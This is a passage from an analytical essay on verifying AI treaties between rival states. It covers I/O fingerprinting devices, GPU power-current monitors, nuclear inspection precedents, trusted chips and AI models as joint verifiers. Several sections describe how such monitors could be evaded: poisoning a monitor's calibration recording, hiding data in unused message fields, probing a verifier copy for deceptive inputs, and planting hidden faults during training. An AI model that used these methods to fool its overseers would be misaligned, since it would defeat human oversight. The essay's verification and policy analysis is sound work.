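*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes the closest equivalent to the gate at Votkinsk, a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. For each piece of traffic it would compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change but cannot be used to recover them. The inspecting state would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. Inspectors would later pick hashes at random, and the operator would have to send the matching data to a sealed facility for checking. The operator could monitor the line carrying the hashes to make sure nothing else left on it. The device would also rewrite the unused parts of network messages, where an operator might hide information.

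Random checks are powerful when there are enough of them. If a fraction p of the operator's records are false and inspectors check k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With 3,200 checks, inspectors would have a 96% chance of catching an operator who falsified one record in a thousand. By the same formula, the eight openings a year at Votkinsk would have had a 57% chance of catching a factory that hid a banned missile in one canister out of ten.

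Nobody has yet built the device. Cankaya and colleagues think a demonstration version would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Others would still have to search for hidden data centres, guard the building and provide the sealed facility, among other things. The device would also monitor only what leaves by cable, so a state could still train a forbidden model inside, and someone might memorise the results and carry them out. Amodo's pilot, which also uses network taps, is an attempt at some of the missing parts.

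Sensors have progressed further, at least in the laboratory. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200, an advanced AI chip, and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. Detectors in earlier studies learned from labelled examples of training, but their detection rates fell sharply against some disguises they had not been prepared for, in one case to 43%. Kimpson's monitor learned only the patterns of permitted work, in which the chip sat idle or answered requests, and flagged anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 scored episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm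 in 8.8 hours.

An inspector who used this method would learn almost nothing about the model, so it stays well within the upper limit. Whether it meets the lower limit is less certain. The test used one chip and a tiny model, and nobody adjusted the disguises to beat the monitor. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour. A real system would have to look for alarms from many chips at once, because each alarm that inspectors took seriously would be a reason to demand a closer look, which risks exposing secrets.

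The operator can also cheat while the inspectors are recording what permitted work looks like. Kimpson mixed 18 samples of training into 340 samples from the recording used to set the alarm threshold, equivalent to about ninety seconds in half an hour, and the monitor then missed one kind of hidden training completely. It raised no alarms that would have revealed the problem, and it still recognised undisguised training, so it would have passed the obvious test. To prevent this, inspectors would need to be sure what the chips were running during the recording. For at least that half hour, they would need the kind of access to the host's chips that the sensor was supposed to make unnecessary.

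In each of these schemes, routine checks reveal little. The difficulty comes when something looks wrong, because a person or machine must then examine the real data. The sealed facility for doing this is the part furthest from completion. Each scheme depends on both states trusting that facility, which is the main argument for developing it together.

Developing the tool with a rival has dangers even if the finished tool leaks nothing. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues assessed whether cooperation in each field of research could advance dangerous capabilities, give away sensitive information or create openings for sabotage and other harm. They concluded that verification was one of the more suitable fields for cooperation. This is surely right for a probe around a power cable, since a rival learns nothing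 from it that would improve a model. The sealed facility is a harder case because the engineers who design its locks will know better than anyone where the locks are weak, and half of those engineers will work for the other side.

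## Building the checking instrument together

Engineers from rival states have seldom built a checking instrument together. In most agreements between two states, each sends its own inspectors, as at Votkinsk. In many larger treaties, a separate body sends inspectors and reports to the members. A joint AI verifier would need a rarer arrangement, in which the rivals build one instrument, give it access to their secrets and rely on its results.

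These arrangements require governments to trust different things. A government that sends its own inspectors can believe their reports, and worries mainly about what the other side's inspectors will see. A government that relies on a separate body has to trust that body's staff. A government that uses a shared instrument has to trust a machine that its rival's engineers helped design, both when the machine examines the government's own secrets and when it examines the rival's.

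### Who has done the inspecting

At a research event held by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre in April 2026, two teams analysed the same data on 99 verification mechanisms in agreements from 1959 to 2015. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found that states inspected each other in 58 of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral agreements (95%). In multilateral agreements, states inspected each other in 53% of the mechanisms, bodies created by the treaty did the inspecting in 26%, and existing outside bodies did it in 21%.

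In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari explain the difference partly by convenience. Two states can manage mutual inspection, but a hundred states would have to manage it across 4,950 pairs. An accused government also finds it harder to dismiss findings as political when they come from a neutral secretariat. Andersson Sundén's team therefore wants a new inspectorate for a multilateral AI treaty, while Chennery and colleagues would begin with bilateral agreements under which governments oversee AI laboratories. The first team counts 33 agreements and the second counts 31, but both count the same number of mechanisms, so the extra two agreements do not affect the percentages.

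On these figures, the United States and China would most likely inspect each other. But the data cover only signed agreements, so they leave out the complete test ban that failed in 1963 and any shared instrument that governments planned and then abandoned. One treaty can contain several of the 58 mechanisms, and negotiators copy from earlier treaties, so the mechanisms aren't 58 separate decisions. The teams also sorted mechanisms by who inspected, regardless of who had built the equipment. We therefore can't work out from the percentages how often rivals have tried to share an instrument, or how often it worked.

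The data are more useful on challenge inspections, in which one state demands a search of a suspicious site. Institutional bodies carry out 9 of the 13 in the data, although they account for only 21% of all mechanisms. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that states tend not to demand such a search when a great power backs the suspect, and they suggest automatic alarms. An alarm raised by a shared instrument would suit an agreement between two great powers, where any accusation is a diplomatic event, because neither government would have to decide to accuse the other.

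### Four precedents

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima explosion, but it did not take effect for sixteen years. The Reagan administration suspected that some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit and doubted that distant seismometers could settle the matter. It wanted to measure each explosion with a cable lowered into the ground beside the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the size of the explosion. The Soviet government preferred seismology. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and a month later American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan.

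Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping to advance arms control agreements. The two governments signed new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December, two months after the last Soviet nuclear test. The danger of nuclear war gave both sides a reason to cooperate, but they had the same reason in 1974. The temptation to cheat was fairly small, since a test slightly above the limit would hardly have changed the balance of power. Neither side had to trust a common instrument either, because each brought its own equipment and could compare results.

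The Trilateral Initiative came closer to a joint verifier. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency began working out how the agency could check that plutonium from dismantled warheads was staying out of new ones. The plutonium's shape, mass and exact composition were secret, and the agency's inspectors came from many countries, including some without nuclear weapons. Engineers proposed an information barrier, a device that measures something secret and shows only an agreed answer. Inspectors would place a closed container in a shielded chamber, where detectors would record its neutrons and gamma rays. A computer would compare the readings with agreed thresholds and switch on a green light if the container held enough weapons-grade plutonium.

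Russian engineers, with help from the American weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore, built a version at Sarov, where the Soviet Union had designed its first atomic bomb. They demonstrated it in 2009, but by then nobody had a use for it because the initiative had ended in 2002 with a draft agreement that neither government put into effect.

Despite the high stakes, rival weapons laboratories worked together on an instrument for examining some of their most sensitive material. But their governments had little reason to go through with the inspections. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the gains from agreement were too small. The plutonium was already surplus and each country still had thousands of warheads, so neither became much less safe when the inspections never began.

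The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let its members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory with cameras and other sensors of limited resolution. Experts from the member states examined each aircraft and tested its cameras over marked targets before approving it. Bucknall and colleagues note that the observed country could inspect the aircraft again before a flight, or insist on supplying its own aircraft. The members flew more than 1,500 missions. The United States withdrew in 2020, complaining of Russian restrictions on flights, and Russia followed in 2021.

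Shared sensors were acceptable partly because little depended on them. American and Russian satellites already took sharper pictures, so the flights exposed little and mainly helped smaller members. The low stakes also made the treaty easy to leave. Approval became harder when digital cameras replaced film, because camera software can do things its owner has not declared. In September 2018 American officials refused to approve the digital equipment on a new Russian aircraft, but approved it later that month.

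Argentina and Brazil have gone furthest in sharing the work of inspection. Both had secret uranium enrichment programmes under military rule. After civilians took power, the two presidents visited each other's formerly secret plants, and in 1991 the countries created a joint agency, ABACC, which still keeps account of their nuclear materials. Brazilians inspect Argentine sites on its behalf and Argentines inspect Brazilian ones, while the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects both. At Resende, Brazil put screens around its centrifuges to protect the industrial secrets in their design, so inspectors had to rely largely on what went into the plant and what came out.

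A nuclear race would have been ruinous for both Argentina and Brazil, and this risk probably helped them cooperate. But cooperation was also easier because neither had a bomb, they had settled a long dispute over river dams in 1979, and their new civilian governments wanted to control their generals.

The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Precedent | What the rivals shared | Danger if secrets leaked | Gains from agreement | What became of it |
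|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Verification Experiment | Access to two test sites, with separate instruments | Moderate | Moderate | Helped bring a treaty into force |
| Trilateral Initiative | The development of an instrument | High | Low | A version worked, but nobody used it |
| Open Skies | Approved aircraft and sensors | Low | Low to moderate | Long use, then both big powers left |
| ABACC | An inspectorate | Moderate | High | Still operating |

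The gains from agreement match these outcomes better than the danger of a leak does, though four cases are too few to rule out luck. All four projects also began while relations were improving, so they can't show whether high stakes would push two governments to build an instrument together while relations were getting worse.

### Certification and authentication

A shared instrument has to give two governments different assurances. The host needs certification, meaning confidence that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector needs authentication, meaning confidence that it reports truthfully. The host will fear a hidden transmitter in a device the inspector supplies, while the inspector will fear that a device the host supplies is rigged to show a green light regardless of what is in the chamber.

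Once a device has measured a warhead, its memory may contain secrets, so the host will not let the inspector open it or take it home. This gives the host an advantage, because the inspector has to do all the checking beforehand and then be sure that nobody has altered the device since.

Engineers have found partial remedies. The device at Sarov could run in an open mode, in which it displayed all its readings from plutonium that was not secret, so inspectors could check that it measured correctly. In its secure mode it showed only the lights. A dishonest builder might still make a device that worked properly only in open mode, so inspectors would also want to look inside. Suppose the host builds ten copies, and the inspectors choose one at random for use and take the other nine apart. If the inspectors can recognise a rigged copy, a host that rigs one has a 90% chance of being caught, and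 a host that rigs two or more is certain to be caught.

American experience shows that information barriers can work on real weapons. According to NTI, a system called CIVET passed field trials in the 1990s and checked warheads and their components in several exercises, and Sandia National Laboratories later adapted it. But *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* (Lyu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) points out that governments have never agreed on how to build such a barrier. The systems are complex, and each side has to believe that the other hasn't hidden a back door in the electronics.

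A human third party has the same two problems. Coe and Vaynman say a state may suspect such a monitor of bias, and bias would be a failure of authentication. Infiltration by an enemy, as reportedly happened in Iraq, would be a failure of certification. Replacing the staff with a machine moves both worries to the engineers who build it. This is still some improvement, because both governments can test a machine many times before it handles anything secret, and they can't test an inspector's loyalty that way.

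### Instruments that never hold the secret

Physicists have looked for a way to check warheads with an instrument that never contains the secret. In a 2014 method that Lyu and colleagues describe, the host first measures a warhead that serves as a template. It then loads each detector with the difference between a fixed total and the template's reading. If the total is 1,000 and the template sends 300 neutrons to one detector, the host loads that detector with 700. A genuine warhead of the same type adds 300 more, which brings the detector to 1,000. Every other detector also reads 1,000, whatever the warhead's shape, so the inspector sees a blank picture. If a fake sends only 200 neutrons to that detector, it reads 900 and the picture is no longer blank.

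FAS's *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* quotes researchers who say that in such a test the sensitive information "is never measured and so does not need to be hidden". In *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*, Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2025) demonstrated a related imaging system that accepted a true match and rejected a false one. They also worked out procedures for authenticating the system, aiming to get it accepted in nuclear facilities.

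These methods depend on a genuine template, because an inspector who compares warheads with a fake one will approve more fakes. Lyu and colleagues at the China Institute of Atomic Energy propose replacing the template with a neural network. In their design, a neutron source makes uranium in the warhead split and give off more neutrons. These pass through a plastic wall with 400 holes, 60% of which the host has plugged in a random pattern unknown to the inspector. The wall scrambles the picture of the warhead. Behind it, 1,024 detectors without electronics count the neutrons, and the network predicts whether the object contains enough highly enriched uranium for a chain reaction.

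One proposal is for a jointly built AI verifier, although it checks warheads instead of AI. After the host declares its nuclear material, the two sides simulate many real and fake warheads, train a neural network on the results and seal it. They also prepare the plastic rods and detectors together. The inspector picks a set of these at random, and the host spot-checks the numbering before building the wall.

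Lyu and colleagues have tested the idea only in computer simulations. The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* (2025) mentions "extremely high accuracy", but the scientific paper gives no figure. In one test, the researchers wanted the network to accept loose pieces of uranium with the same mass and enrichment as a warhead's, as evidence that it does not depend on the warhead's design. But a state could then present loose uranium for dismantling and keep the warhead, though it would have to give up a bomb's worth of uranium.

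The researchers explain their method with a puzzle about a cave. Someone who claims to know the password to a door inside has to come out by whichever passage a challenger names. A bluffer has a 50% chance of succeeding each time, and a 1 in 65,536 chance of succeeding sixteen times in a row. This calculation holds only if the rounds are independent. A network that mistakes a certain kind of fake for a real warhead may well make the same mistake in all sixteen rounds, so repetition gives less protection than it does in the cave.

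A South China Morning Post report carried by The Star listed three obstacles to the system. Its developers had to train it on sensitive nuclear data, convince China's military leaders that it would not leak secrets, and persuade other countries to accept it. By May 2025 they had overcome only the first, so they still faced the certification problem at home, before any American had seen the device.

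A verifier that reads an AI company's code can't avoid holding secrets so easily. Cryptographers can run a model on encrypted data, but *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* gives reported times of hundreds of seconds per token, the word fragment that language models write in. Even at 100 seconds per token, a 1,000-token answer would take nearly 28 hours. For now, an AI verifier would have to read the code unencrypted, as the device at Sarov measured real plutonium, and would need both certification and authentication.

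### Chips that both sides can trust

The most serious technical objection to a joint AI verifier concerns its chips.

1. Neither the United States nor China will entrust its secrets to a chip that the other could have altered.
2. Nobody can check a finished advanced chip thoroughly without destroying it.
3. The companies that make such chips will not let a rival state watch the whole process.
4. A capable AI model has to run on advanced chips.
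5. Therefore the two countries cannot build an AI verifier that both will trust.

The historical record supports the first premise, since decades of arms control talks never produced a chip design that Washington and Moscow both trusted. Harack and colleagues give good reasons for the next two. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and the known way to map them is to photograph and strip off one layer at a time, which destroys the chip. There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so inspectors can learn little for certain about the chips they keep from the ones they destroy. If a single rigged chip among 100,000 were enough to defeat the system, inspectors who destroyed 1,000 at random would find it only 1% of the time.

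The fourth premise is weaker. Harack and colleagues suggest that states could watch each other make chips in older factories, whose methods are less secret. Such chips would be slower, but a treaty verifier often doesn't need to be fast. A government loses little by waiting a week for a verdict on a training run that took months. Nobody has shown how capable a model could usefully run on these chips.

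Simple chips could also guard advanced ones. If everything entering or leaving the AI chips had to pass through simple hardware that both sides had inspected, a rigged AI chip would have great difficulty sending secrets out. This would provide much of what certification requires, but it would not provide authentication, because the rigged chip could still make the verifier falsely report "compliant" and the simple hardware would let that report through.

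The conclusion also doesn't follow if the rivals don't need common chips. In Cankaya and colleagues' scheme, each government uses computers it trusts. A glass splitter with no electronics sends both computers the same light signal, so the machines never connect electrically. When inspectors want a closer look, both computers repeat the calculation in a sealed room, and only a signed verdict leaves, which the host can read first.

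This replaces one shared instrument with two national ones, whose results may differ. If the inspector's computer reports a violation and the host's does not, outsiders can't tell which government has tampered with its machine, or whether different chips have simply produced different results in a borderline case. The inspecting state could invent a violation if one computer's report were enough, and the host could block any finding if both computers had to agree. The governments would need a third machine or a team of people to settle disagreements, and would have to trust that as well.

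Where to put the sealed room is also a problem. If it were in the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose, the host would have to send its best model to a building it does not fully control. If it were in the host's own data centre, the inspecting state would have to worry that the host might tamper with it between visits. Either way, the chips in the room would have held a rival's secrets, so they could probably never leave intact. Inspectors would also have to make sure the room contained no unauthorised transmitter, which Harack and colleagues note is getting harder as transmitters shrink.

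### An AI model as the judge

Even with perfect chips, the governments would have to decide whether to trust the model's answers. Shumailov and colleagues describe a domestic version of this problem, in which a regulator wants to know whether a company stores its customers' data safely and the company wants to protect its business secrets. The two sides agree on a model and a question, then give the model access to the company's code and database. The model may answer only yes or no, and both sides learn if it finds a violation. A treaty verifier could work in much the same way, except that a regulator can turn to the courts.

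A yes-or-no answer protects secrets well, but it doesn't give the accused a specific claim to rebut or the accuser evidence to show its allies. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* allows fuller answers by training a model not to repeat the sensitive parts of what it reads and adding a monitor that rewrites any answer that reveals them. In the paper's tests, very little leaked, and the model's performance on other tasks fell by less than six percentage points. A treaty would be a harder test, because the most useful explanation of a violation may be the same code that the host wants to hide.

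The system can also prove which program it is running. Its chip signs a fingerprint of the program together with a random number the other party has just chosen, so nobody can pass off an old signature as a new one. This authenticates the system only for those who trust the chip's maker. The designers assume everyone does, and mention Intel and Nvidia as examples. That assumption is reasonable for two hospitals, but Beijing is unlikely to accept it for a treaty with the United States.

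A signature also can't show that the program's judgement is sound. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, stress that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, which independent experts can check against objective standards. INF Treaty inspectors, for example, had equipment that could tell a banned missile from a permitted one by the neutrons it emitted. Researchers have no comparable way to look inside an AI model and prove that it will do no harm. Fujimoto and Benz are writing about military AI, but a verifier has the same problem, because either country might have planted a hidden fault during training and neither could prove that it had not.

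The two sides could test the verifier on violations they have planted. If it catches all 300 in a random sample, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of violations of that kind. But the result doesn't cover kinds of violation that nobody planted, and a cheat will look for one of those.

Both governments will want a copy of the model to examine, but Shumailov and colleagues warn that a copy also lets an adversary prepare deceptive inputs in private. Suppose the verifier wrongly approves one disguised violation in 1,000. A state that can test 1,000 disguises on its own copy has about a 63% chance of finding at least one that works. This problem is much worse for an AI verifier than it was for the device at Sarov, because each attempt to fool that device would have needed real nuclear material.

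Keeping some of the tests secret would help. Harack and colleagues suggest that each state do this while the verification system itself is made transparent. The governments might also pick one of several models by lot on the day of an inspection, or require more than one model to approve. But models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, and each extra model adds false alarms. If three independent models each raise a false alarm in 1% of honest cases, about 3% of honest cases will produce at least one.

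Shumailov and colleagues also found a more promising approach almost by accident. They asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, to check proposed solutions to a colouring puzzle. It was right only 35% of the time and recognised only 14% of the correct solutions. Today's models are far stronger, but even this one did better when it wrote a program to check the solutions. Both governments can read and test a short program in a way they can't test a model's judgement. The verifier could write such programs for rules that negotiators can state exactly, such as a limit on computing, and reserve its own judgement for vaguer ones, such as whether a set of documents teaches someone to make a pathogen.

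If the rivals wanted to rule out hidden faults in the model, they could train it together, as Lyu and colleagues propose for the warhead checker. This is realistic for a small network that learns from simulated neutron counts. But training a large language model takes huge amounts of text and thousands of advanced chips, and each side would have to watch the whole process for sabotage. Training one together would also teach both sides how to train a better model, so the project would become a small version of the joint laboratory that Goldstein and Salib want. Starting from a published model would give away less, though its developers might have left hidden faults in it.

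The verifier would also need frequent replacement. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change over cycles of 6 to 24 months, whereas thirteen years passed between the start of the Trilateral Initiative and the demonstration at Sarov. A verifier that took that long to approve would be far weaker than the models it had to check. States could save time by approving the sealed room and its simple outer hardware once and then changing only the model inside. The limits on what could leave the room would stay the same, so the host would face little new risk. The inspecting state would still have to test each new model before trusting it.
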